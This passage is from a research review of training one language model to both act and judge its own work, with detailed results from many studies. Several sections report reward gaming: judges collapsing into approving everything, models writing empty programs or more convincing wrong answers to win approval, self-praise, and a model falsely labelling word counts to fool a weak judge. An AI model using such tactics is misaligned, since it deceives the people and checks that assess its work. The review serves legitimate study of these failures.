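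The paper's introduction calls the overall loss slight, which seems a little generous for ALFWorld and InterCode. On ALFWorld, a 10% loss would lower the final success rate to about 87%, or roughly 13 fewer completed tasks out of 134. The choice of test tasks alone is unlikely to explain that gap, although another training run might give a different one. On InterCode, the score would fall to about 44 if the 10% means points, or about 49 if it means a share of the original score. That drop is less certain because InterCode has only 100 test tasks.

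The shared model still did far better than the same Llama model without fine-tuning, which scored 21.6 on ALFWorld and 32.2 on InterCode with reflection. For a developer who can run only one small model, the drop in performance from sharing weights may be acceptable.

Feng and colleagues think the loss depends on how different the two roles are. In HotpotQA, both the planner and the reflector write ordinary language. In ALFWorld the planner uses a fixed set of commands, and in InterCode it writes SQL, while the reflector writes ordinary language in both. Learning both forms might create conflicts in one set of weights.

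The amount of training data offers another explanation. In the imitation stage, the datasets contained this many examples:

| | Planner examples | Reflector examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6,956 | 1,304 | 5.3 to 1 |
| ALFWorld | 693 | 221 | 3.1 to 1 |
| InterCode | 866 | 97 | 8.9 to 1 |

The imbalance doesn't predict the loss well, because HotpotQA had a more uneven split than ALFWorld but almost no loss. But HotpotQA also had by far the most reflector examples, and a shared model may need a minimum number of training examples for its less common role, whatever the ratio. Since HotpotQA has both more data and more similar roles, these results don't show which of the two explains its small loss.

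RetroAct's results also provide little evidence about success detection, because the reflector receives only attempts that the environment has already marked as failures and never has to decide whether the agent succeeded. The final scores combine both roles, so a drop could come from worse planning or worse advice. RetroAct therefore shows that one small model can learn to act and to give useful advice with a modest loss in performance, which doesn't contradict SELU's finding that a shared model became a poor judge.

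Two differences in training may explain why RetroAct held up better than SELU. RetroAct used rules to check its imitation data and real scores to reward its later advice, whereas SELU relied on the critic's own answers. RetroAct's reflector also learned from varied texts, so it couldn't fit its training data by giving the same answer every time.

Feng and colleagues also report that the planner and reflector helped each other during training, but that claim comes from the version with two models, so it isn't evidence for sharing weights. The gains on the first attempt, before the reflector has given any advice, were small for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 58.0 on its first HotpotQA attempt, below the 61.9 of a planner trained alone.

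### Separating shared weights from poor training data

A controlled experiment would start with one model and one fixed set of attempts, labeled by the simulator as successes or failures. It would fine-tune one copy of the model as an actor, one as a critic and one as both, using the same examples for each role. The critic examples would include failures as well as successes. The critic-only and shared models would then judge the same new attempts, and the experiment would count each kind of mistake separately.

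For a fair comparison, the researchers would also have to try several learning rates and several weights for the judging examples, and give the shared model as many trainable parameters as the two separate models have together. If the shared model matched both specialists under some setting, the damage in SELU would look like a problem of tuning and data. If every setting that preserved good judgment made the actor worse, that would be strong evidence of interference between the roles.

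To find out why judging suffers, the researchers could also train a critic on its usual examples mixed with unrelated text, using as much of that text as there was actor data. If this made judging as much worse as the actor data did, the cause would be general forgetting rather than a conflict between acting and judging. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of any difference came from chance.

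The robot projects already avoid some of SELU's weaknesses. Ghasemipour and colleagues split every training batch equally among their objectives, which included imitating actions and predicting the steps remaining. Their model could learn a prediction from any frame of a demonstration, rather than from just one judged image per attempt. To teach their model to judge whether a task is complete, Zhai and colleagues paired each finished state with an unfinished one from the same video, so a model can't fit the data by always answering yes.

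These choices would be sensible in any shared model. Zhai and colleagues' comparison of actors with and without progress training measures how much learning to judge improves acting, but the robot results don't measure how much sharing weights makes the critic worse.

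## Whether training for one role improves the other

SELU's shared model became a worse judge after training, but its labels came from the critic itself, so bad data may have caused some of the decline. Researchers can measure more cleanly how training for one role affects the other when a checker supplies correct labels. Most of these studies use mathematics or code, where correct labels are easy to get, but two use agents.

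### Solving and judging mathematics problems

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each learned only to solve problems, and earned a reward when its final answer matched the reference answer. Another copy learned only to judge, in a repeated cycle:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems.
2. A rule-based checker marks each solution right or wrong.
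3. A filter removes malformed solutions and any problem on which all eight attempts failed. It then picks 128 solutions from a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model reads a problem with one of these solutions and says whether the solution is correct. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the checker's mark.

A model's solutions are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, so without the even split, the model could earn most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict.

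The researchers then had all the models judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model size | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% (+0.4) | 62.3% (+16.7) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% (−4.6) | 65.7% (+5.9) |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% (+4.4) | 69.5% (+5.0) |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems had little effect on their judging or made it worse, but it improved the largest model's judging almost as much as training it to judge did. The study tested only three sizes, which is too few to tell whether the asymmetry fades as models grow.

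These figures don't measure self-judgment. Chen and colleagues plot its accuracy over the course of training, but only for the smallest model. That model's verdicts on its own solutions improved a great deal as it learned to judge, but not as it learned to solve. In a further experiment, the same model wrote many solutions to each problem and chose an answer by majority vote, with or without its own verdicts as extra evidence. On the MATH500 benchmark, adding the verdicts changed the score by +0.2 points for the untrained model, −1.2 after training to solve and +1.2 after training to judge.

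The more surprising result is how well the judging-trained models could solve problems. This table averages six benchmarks:

| Model size | Trained to solve | Tokens per solution | Trained to judge | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

The models trained only to judge were about as accurate as those trained to solve, and their solutions were 24% to 74% shorter. But this comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. The majority-vote experiment suggests that the smallest model gained little from either. It scored 52.2% on MATH500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Two kinds of training can easily lead to similar accuracy when neither has a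 large effect.

Chen and colleagues think the solutions are shorter because the model detects its errors sooner. To test this, they inserted errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the judging-trained model recovered most often. Another possible reason is that rewarding correct answers lengthens a model's solutions, and the judging-trained models were not trained with that reward. Knowing the untrained models' solution lengths would help to separate these explanations.

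### Learning to choose between two actions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, tested whether practice at judging actions also helps a model act as an agent. They started with recordings of successful expert runs. At each step, the untrained model proposed its own action. If that action differed from the expert's, they showed the model both in random order and let it reason freely before choosing. The model earned a reward of 1 for picking the expert's action and, on most benchmarks, 0.1 for naming any other action the environment allowed.

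This stage, called ACT, came before ordinary training. In ordinary training, the model imitated the expert and then, in some versions, learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning (RL). The finished agent acts without comparing options. The third benchmark, ScienceWorld, simulates school science experiments and gives a score from 0 to 100. The other two columns show success rates.

| Model and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
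|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 85.7% | 28.0% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, ACT then imitation | 89.8% | 32.0% | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation and RL | 94.3% | 39.5% | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ACT, imitation and RL | 96.2% | 42.8% | 34.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, imitation and RL | 81.7% | 23.4% | 12.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, ACT, imitation and RL | 87.1% | 24.1% | 21.7 |

Longer training can't explain most of these gains. When the researchers used the same number of extra passes through the data for more imitation training, Qwen's ScienceWorld score barely changed, and extra RL lowered its results on every benchmark. On WebShop, however, extra imitation training did nearly as well as ACT, scoring 31.4% compared with ACT's 32.0%.

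One ALFWorld run shows the kind of behaviour that may account for the gains. The agent cleaned a spoon and tried to put it on the dining table, but nothing happened. After two more failed attempts, it worked out that it was still at the sink and walked to the table. In a similar situation, an agent trained only by imitation repeated the same failing command more than 30 times.

ACT also made the model much better at judging actions. On 400 new pairs of actions, Qwen picked the expert's action 45.0% of the time before training and 86.5% afterwards. The low starting score is consistent with the model preferring its own proposals, since the untrained model had proposed the other action in each pair. Some of its answers may also have named neither action, which would have lowered the score.

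The expert's choice is an imperfect label, because the model's own proposal is sometimes just as good. The task is also easier than success detection in one respect, because one of the two actions always comes from an expert. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues measured judging only at the end of the ACT stage. Their results show that practice in judging can improve an agent's actions, but not whether the finished agent still judges well.

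### A solver and a critic that learn together

*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of weights for both roles throughout training. The model attempts a task, and the environment reports whether it succeeded. After a failure, the same model, with a different prompt, reads the trajectory and writes advice, and then the actor tries again. The critic's reward is 1 if the new attempt succeeds and the change in score otherwise.

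One way to keep the roles from disrupting each other is to compare each role's rewards only with other rewards for that role. Late in training on ALFWorld, the actor's average reward was above 0.9 and the critic's was about 0.6, so if the rewards had been pooled, much of the critic's useful advice would have scored below average.

The second adjustment concerns what the actor learns from an attempt that succeeded with advice. Each token in that attempt gets a weight:

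weight = probability of the token without the advice / probability of the token with it

Suppose the critic advises heating the mug first. If the actor would choose the microwave with probability 0.8 with this advice but only 0.02 without it, the weight is 0.02/0.8 = 0.025, and the actor learns very little from that choice. The weighting is meant to keep the actor from depending on advice it won't have later, but it also means the actor learns least from the steps where the advice made the most difference.

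The comparison with Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that also uses critiques in training, shows how much the new elements add:

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 81.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, Critique-GRPO | 91.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, ICRL | 92.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Critique-GRPO | 90.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ICRL | 90.5% | 76.0% |

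The earlier method already achieved most of the improvement on ALFWorld, so training the critic alongside the actor seems to add little on that benchmark.

The critic learned to give concise advice. When Lin and colleagues let the trained 8-billion-parameter model retry its ALFWorld failures with its own advice, its success rate rose from 90.5% to 95.0%. With advice from the much larger Qwen3-32B, it rose to 94.5%, but that advice used about nine times as many tokens. Lin and colleagues did not report how often the same actor succeeds on a second attempt without advice, or with advice from an untrained model of the same size.

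The critic's reward has the same flaw, because it gives full credit for a successful retry even if the actor would have succeeded without the critique. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a method that continues each run twice from the same point, once with the advice and once without, and rewards the critic for the difference in outcome. The method keeps the agent's own weights fixed.

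ICRL provides the best evidence here that one set of weights can learn both to act and to give advice. But its critic, like RetroAct's reflector, sees only attempts that the environment has marked as failures, so the study doesn't test whether the critic can tell success from failure. It also doesn't compare the shared model with two separately trained models, so it can't show how much sharing weights hurts performance.

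### Judging the model's current work

A model makes different mistakes as it learns, so a judge trained on the model's old work may be poorly prepared to assess its new work. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *V1* by training Qwen3-4B both to write programs and to judge them, with test cases as the ground truth.

Their judge compares two programs at a time, because models tend to give too many high scores when they judge programs one by one. On one problem, an untrained model gave the maximum score to 12 of its 16 attempts. Comparing also worked better for an agent without any extra training. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 software issues, and taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues. Picking the patch with the best individual score resolved 28.3%, and picking the winner of a series of comparisons resolved 33.3%.

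During training, the model scores both programs in a pair, and the method rescales each score to between 0 and 1. The true value is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward for each score is:

reward = 1 − distance from the true value, if that distance is at most 0.2, and otherwise 0

A score of 0.9 for a correct program earns 0.9, while a score of 0.7 earns nothing. Without this cutoff, the model learned to give everything a middling score, which always earned half of the reward. When both programs in a pair could be wrong, the model also began to write empty programs, which were easy to reject and so earned it a high reward as a judge. The researchers fixed this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. A model that produces the work it judges can therefore game its reward even when the labels are correct.

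With these fixes, training the model to judge programs as well as write them raised its success rate on a single attempt by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on three benchmarks, compared with training it only to write them. Both versions produced the same number of outputs per problem, eight, but the joint version used four of them for judging.

To test whether it matters that the judge trains on the model's current programs, Singh and colleagues trained another version on programs the model had written before training began. This version did worse on all three benchmarks when it chose among its own attempts. That score depends on both writing and choosing, so it doesn't show which ability suffered. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) provides more direct evidence, though from training without correct labels. When the judge was frozen while the solver changed, the judge's error rate kept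 rising.

Judging fresh solutions adds compute to training, because each verdict is another output to generate. *FABSVer* (2026) avoids this by having the model solve a problem and judge its answer in a single response. In Khullar and colleagues' coding tests, though, self-attribution bias harmed a model's ratings most when it solved and judged in the same response.

### A critic of images that became a better solver

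*LLaVA-Critic-R1* gives the most detailed comparison of ways to train both roles. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, and 40,000 questions about images. Each question came with two answers, and a person or a GPT model had labeled one as better or both as equally good. The model reasoned about the answers and earned most of its reward for agreeing with the label.

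The model's average on two judging benchmarks rose from 61.3 to 68.1, and its average on 22 other tests of perception and reasoning rose from about 53.4 to 56.4. The part of the reward given for reasoning before answering was not the main cause. Rewarding only that format raised the average over all 24 tests by 0.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the full method. The model's success rate as an agent on OSWorld also rose, from 2.7% to 3.5%, but it was so weak there that this gain means little.

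The trained model could use its judging ability on its own work. It answered each question in five benchmarks 128 times and picked a winner by comparing answers in pairs. A single answer scored 54.9 on average, a majority vote 58.3, the untrained model's choice 59.4, and the trained model's own choice 64.0. A perfect judge would have scored 93.9, although with 128 attempts some of the correct answers would be lucky guesses.

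The researchers also had 70,000 ordinary questions for training the model to solve problems, and they combined the two datasets in several ways:

| Training | Judging | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| Judging only | 68.1 | 56.4 |
| Solving only | 57.2 | 56.7 |
| Both, mixed together | 64.9 | 55.5 |
| Judging, then solving | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| Solving, then judging | 64.9 | 57.5 |

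Training the model to judge also improved its solving, but it became a worse judge when trained to solve. Chen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their smaller models. When the solving training came second, it undid most of the earlier gain in judging. The mixed training still left the model better at both roles than it was at the start, so combining them does not have to damage either.

### Which differences from SELU have been tested

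SELU trained its shared model by imitation, on both roles at the same time. The model's training labels for judging were all "yes", and they came from the critic. The later methods changed several of these conditions at once, so their success doesn't show which change mattered, though some of the studies did test one change separately.

The best-tested difference in training method is between rewarding correct verdicts and imitating written explanations and verdicts. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, both methods used the same 40,000 comparisons. Imitation raised the judging score only from 61.3 to 62.0 and lowered the average on the other tests from 53.4 to 52.8. Rewarding correct verdicts did far better on both measures.

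The agent experiments suggest that reasoning is essential to this transfer. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward in their ACT stage with imitation of the correct choice and changed nothing else, most of the gain over skipping the stage disappeared. The model scored 94.8% on ALFWorld, 37.7% on WebShop and 30.1 on ScienceWorld. Most of the gain also disappeared when they kept the reward but told the model to choose without reasoning, which gave 94.5%, 38.5% and 28.1%. A reward may help mainly because it lets the model find reasoning that leads to good verdicts.

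Training may also help because the model practises on text it wrote itself. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a judge to match the feedback that the same model gives when it can see the reference solution. Training the judge to copy finished examples of this feedback failed, but training it to match the feedback while writing its own worked, even though this is still a form of imitation.

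However, training a model to solve problems can make it a worse judge even when the training rewards correct answers, as happened in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* and with Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model.

Several studies have trained the two roles in separate phases, with modest results. Chen and colleagues compared mixing the roles in every training step with alternating between them. Alternation improved average solving accuracy by 1.6, 0.9 and 3.1 points for the three model sizes. The paper doesn't report these models' judging accuracy, so it is unknown whether alternation preserves judging ability. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, training the roles in sequence gave better solving than mixing them, but no better judging. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) also alternates between two roles, but the agent's second role is to predict its own next tool call. It uses four updates for acting and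 then eight for predicting, because the two roles' outputs and rewards differ so much that training them together was difficult.

None of these studies removed label balancing to measure its effect. The argument for balanced labels is strong, but *V1* worked without them. Each pair in *V1* contains at least one correct program, so a judge that approved everything would earn at least half the reward.

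None of these studies varied the quality of the labels while holding the rest of the training fixed. Correct labels are evidently not enough for a large gain. *ReSI-Math* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate judge on verdicts from a rule-based checker, and the judge's score on a general judging benchmark rose from 66.6% to 67.4%, or three more correct choices out of 350. The labels may not have to be perfect either, since *LLaVA-Critic-R1* learned from preferences that came partly from a GPT model. But those labels were fixed before training began, so the model could not increase its reward by changing the standard it was scored against.

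## What happens when a model's own verdict is its training reward

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write answers to instructions and score them out of five, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answers. Over two rounds, its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, and its answers more than doubled in length. The researchers left open whether a model could learn to raise its own scores without writing better answers.

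A model whose judge shares its weights could increase its reward by judging its work more leniently, without doing the work any better. Most of the experiments below use single answers, such as solutions to math problems, rather than agent trajectories. The closest agent experiment in the earlier sections is SELU, where a damaged critic would have chosen the training data for the next round.

### Two routes to a higher score

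For a given task, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and R(y) the score that the same model then gives it. Both depend on the same weights, θ. Training tries to raise the average score:

J(θ) = sum over all answers of π(y) × R(y)

Because θ affects both factors, a small change in the weights changes J in two ways:

change in J = sum of [change in π(y)] × R(y) + sum of π(y) × [change in R(y)]

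The first sum grows when the model shifts toward answers that the judge already scores highly. The second grows when the judge gives higher scores to answers that the model already writes. With an outside judge, R doesn't depend on θ, so the second sum is zero.

Suppose a model meets 60% of the requirements in its instructions. When it judges its own work, it passes 90% of the requirements it has met and 30% of those it has missed, so its average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If it learns to meet 80% of the requirements, the reward rises to 0.78. The reward also rises to 0.78 if the model gets no better at the task but starts passing 60% of the requirements it has missed.

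GRPO normally treats each reward as a fixed number, so its gradient leaves out how changing the weights changes the reward. But when the actor and judge share weights, an update meant for the actor also changes the judge. If training also optimises the verdicts for a higher score, it can raise the reward directly by making the judge more lenient.

### Always-yes collapse

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this at Cohere with Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The tasks were instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Before training, another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The judge answered each question separately, and the basic reward was the share of "yes" answers, so a response that met two of the three Paris requirements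 would earn 2/3.

Checklists help because errors on separate items partly cancel out. The variance of a single yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 1/4. If the errors on K items are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4K), or about 0.04 for a checklist of six. But a response can earn partial credit without following the whole instruction. With GPT-OSS-20B as an outside judge, checklists gave a better result (84.2%) than a single overall verdict (80.8%). With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict did slightly better.

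These scores come from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The researchers used such a program to measure the results, but not to train the model, except in one reference run. The runs had different lengths, which matters when comparing them:

| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Shared weights, no stabilisers | 400 | 55.1% |
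| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Shared weights, best set of stabilisers | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Rule-based checker | 200 | 87.2% |

In the second row, the model's measured reward rose while its real performance fell by almost 19 points. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, in which the judge comes to approve nearly every response on every item.

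They give two causes. First, the judge starts with the same tendencies as the actor, so it tends to be overconfident about the responses the actor produces most readily. Lu and colleagues' finding that models accept more wrong answers from similar models is consistent with this. Second, the two roles share one update, and nothing in that update favors better responses over more lenient verdicts.

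The frozen copy helps separate these causes because it had the same habits as the actor but couldn't become more lenient. With the frozen copy as judge, the actor neither improved nor got worse. This suggests that shared habits can explain why the model learned nothing useful from its own verdicts, while the shared update explains most of the fall. The comparison would be stronger if both runs had lasted 400 steps.

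Blanket approval alone doesn't explain the fall either. If the judge gave every response full marks, GRPO would have no differences to learn from, and performance should level off rather than fall. The judge may have approved bad responses unevenly before that point, training the actor in the wrong direction, or the updates to the judge may have damaged the actor directly.

A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful if the actor can't change it. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly passed about 28% of the requirements that the starting model's responses missed, yet training on its verdicts raised the model's IFEval score by more than eight points in 200 steps.

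### What the stabilisers added

Dash and colleagues used four measures to keep the shared judge honest:

- **Several votes.** The judge answers each checklist question three or eight times, so one stray verdict has less effect on the reward.
- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a judge on a fixed set of responses with known labels, and earns a reward for giving the right verdict.
- **Replay.** The same training includes the model's current responses, labelled by its own votes. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and as missed if at most 37.5% are. The method discards anything in between.
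- **A penalty on approval.** When a response fails the checklist as a whole, the method penalises "yes" votes on its items.

Only the labelled examples bring in information from outside the training loop. Replay shows the judge the actor's current mistakes, but it labels a mistake as correct if the judge approves it in every vote.

The penalty is also crude. If a response has three bullet points about Paris but uses the word "travel", the judge is right to say "yes" to the question about bullet points, but the penalty can still discourage that vote. This may be why a heavier penalty gave a worse result:

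| Stabilisers | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Labelled examples and replay, 3 votes | 76.3% |
| Labelled examples and replay, 8 votes | 77.0% |

The best version scored about three points higher than the starting model. With 541 prompts, each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance. The researchers tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each setting, which tends to inflate the results.

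These runs don't show which measure prevents collapse, because they all include labelled examples and vary the penalty's weight without removing it. They also stopped at 100 steps, whereas the 55.1% result came after 400. The stabilised model avoided collapse for that long, but showing that it stays stable would take a longer run.

### Learning to write more convincing mistakes

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found, using school mathematics problems, that keeping the judge fixed closes only one of the two routes. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the approved answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

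After two rounds of training, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. To test whether the judge had simply become more lenient, Zhou gave the new answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a sample of 128 problems, the frozen copy passed 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

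Other models also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share that a Llama judge passed rose from 48% to 57%, and the share that a Gemma judge passed rose from 76% to 92%. When Zhou trained the model on a reward that required approval from judges in three model families, the share of its wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 41% to 73%. The model's accuracy did not improve.

How far the approval rate can rise above the true success rate depends on how often the actor fails:

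approval rate − success rate = (1 − success rate) × false-positive rate − success rate × false-negative rate

The gap therefore can't exceed the failure rate. In Zhou's main experiment, that limit was about 79 points and the gap reached 74. When the model could reason normally, it solved 84% of a related set of problems, and the gap was 9 points. For an agent that succeeds on 22% of its tasks, as UI-TARS-1.5 did on OSWorld, the limit would be 78 points, though Zhou did not test agents.

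The most effective way to stop the judge from approving wrong answers was to make it commit to its own answer before comparing it with the actor's. When told to rework the problem, the judge still approved 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it approved 1.2%, even though it could see the actor's answer. In another experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the actor's answer, then approved that answer only if the two matched. With this verdict as the training reward, the judge approved none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the actor's accuracy stayed about the same.

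The remedy was tested under unusually favorable conditions. Zhou had deliberately weakened the actor by making it answer in a short fixed format, while the judge could reason and reach the right answer about 93% of the time. In a coding test, having a small judge commit to its own solution first made it slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Judging an agent's work this way could also mean redoing the whole task, and two successful trajectories need not match.

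A model can also raise its score from the judge more crudely, by praising itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what an agent's environment will return after an action, and warns that the model can learn to insert such praise into its predictions without making them more accurate.

### When updating the judge helps

*Soft-SVeRL* suggests that the judge should stay frozen, but *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* found the opposite. That study trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems without correct answers, using one set of weights for both roles. These are its results on AIME25, a competition with 30 problems:

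| Training | Accuracy of a single attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8% |
| Majority vote only | 3.3% |
| Majority vote and frozen judge | 9.8% |
| Majority vote and updated judge | 18.2% |
| Correct answers as reward | 22.5% |

Thirty problems is a small sample, but freezing the judge also lowered performance on the other four benchmarks in the comparison, which is consistent with the frozen judge's rising error rate.

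Updating the judge didn't make it approve everything, probably because it wasn't rewarded for approving. The model answers each problem 64 times. If at least 60% of the answers agree, the method treats the most common answer as correct and uses it to train both the actor and the judge. If fewer than 40% agree, the judge checks the five most common answers, and the method chooses among those the judge approves, or skips the problem if the judge approves none. Between those thresholds, the method trains the actor on the most common answer without involving the judge.

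The judge earns +1 for a verdict that matches the chosen label, −0.3 for rejecting an answer labelled correct and −0.8 for approving one labelled wrong. If it checks three different answers and only one is labelled correct, a judge that matches every label averages 1, while a judge that approves all three averages (1 − 0.8 − 0.8)/3 = −0.2. In the unprotected version of *Soft-SVeRL*, by contrast, approving an answer raised the reward whether or not the answer was correct.

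This suggests that updating the judge helps when its reward depends on whether its verdicts are right, even if the labels are imperfect, and does harm when the judge can increase its reward by approving more. That would reconcile the two studies. The labelled examples in *Soft-SVeRL* moved its training toward rewarding correct verdicts. But the studies also differ in tasks and models, so neither tests this explanation directly.

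Even with a heavier penalty for false approval, the judge's false-positive ratio settled at about 0.6. A judge this lenient can still help because much of the benefit comes from the majority vote.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) had already found in *CoVerRL* that updating both roles helps. Their method also starts from a majority vote, but it then labels solutions with the most common answer correct and those with the rarest answer wrong, and trains the judge on equal numbers of each. Freezing the judge lowered a small Qwen3 model's first-attempt accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 69.0% to 64.6%.

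In a related method without that balance, the judge instead learned to reject nearly everything, and the model's final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. The researchers blame the unbalanced data, but that method also used PPO, while theirs used GRPO. A shared judge can evidently become too harsh as well as too lenient, depending on which verdict its training favours.

Part of the reported gain in self-judgment comes from the model getting better at solving the problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging its own MATH500 solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, but a judge that approved every solution would have improved from about 50% to 77%. The model's advantage over that baseline grew from about 4 points to 10. In a separate measurement during training of the small Qwen3 model, the share of wrong answers that the judge caught rose from 22% to nearly 50%.

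### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote is also a verdict from the model being trained. The model can raise this reward by giving the same answer more often, right or wrong, though not by approving more. Pan and colleagues found that under plain majority-vote training, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% as the answers became more alike.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), Ding describes self-assessed reward approaching its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives one answer to every problem. This collapse happens only when training uses many problems. Ding argues that because the problems share parameters, a small push toward one answer spreads between them and grows. In a small transformer, removing the direction that the problems shared prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

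Sampling more varied answers doesn't necessarily help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, changes how fast the collapse happens but not whether it happens. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* instead added a small bonus for solutions of unusual length that reached the agreed answer. Without that bonus, accuracy on AIME25 fell from 18.2% to 13.5%, so the training's success did not depend on the updated judge alone.

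Majority voting is also hard to apply to agents. A program can count matching final answers, such as "42", but two agents can complete the same purchase through different pages, and a shortcut that many agents take may be a mistake. Checklists suit such tasks better, though *Soft-SVeRL* used them only for single responses.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment separately

Another approach gives the model one reward for its work and a separate reward for assessing that work honestly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical proofs. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, an earlier version of the model tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separate judge could easily find the flaws.

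They first trained that judge on proofs that experts had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge can give a flawed proof the right score but cite flaws that don't exist, so they also trained a second judge to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding this check to the first judge's reward raised the average quality of its analyses, as rated by the second judge, from 0.85 to 0.96. This rating applies to the first judge, which is separate from the model writing the proofs, so it doesn't measure that model's honesty.

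The proof writer then learned to produce a proof followed by its own analysis and score. If both are in the required format, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − error in its own score) × quality of its analysis

The separate judge supplies the proof score and the quality rating. A model that rates its worthless proof as worthless, with a sound analysis, receives a reward of 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect receives 0. A correct proof with an accurate analysis receives 1. Overrating a bad proof therefore never raises the reward, and the best way to raise it is to find and fix the flaws before finishing.

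In each round, the researchers trained the judge first and then used its weights as the starting point for the proof writer. The two were then separate copies, so training the proof writer couldn't make the judge scoring it more lenient. Later rounds merged both skills back into one model, and in the last two rounds an automated process that ran many analyses of each proof replaced the human labels.

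On problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, the separate judge rated the proofs the model scored highest above the model's average proof. In a larger search, the final model both wrote and checked the proofs, and human experts confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. When it failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof. These results show that the self-assessments are useful, but they don't include a false-positive rate, and the model may still have accepted some flawed proofs.

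OpenAI's confessions method separates the rewards more completely. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what the user asked for and reports whether it complied. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the confession's reward depends only on honesty, and that admitting to bad behaviour doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

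Honesty can earn more reward than lying even when the judge of confessions can be fooled. Suppose a false denial gets past the judge half the time. A truthful admission still earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time, which should be easy when the model can point to the evidence.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers. But the confessions became more accurate, eventually identifying nearly 100% of the failures. In one example, the model wrote in its confession that the counts were wrong despite the labels.

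Confessions could help with reports like those in Owen and Bye's study, where the models knew about a problem and left it out. They would help less when the model doesn't know that it failed. Barak and colleagues found that confessions were more likely to miss failures caused by confusion than deliberate ones, and the patch reviewers' mistakes in Kaddour and colleagues' study look more like confusion.

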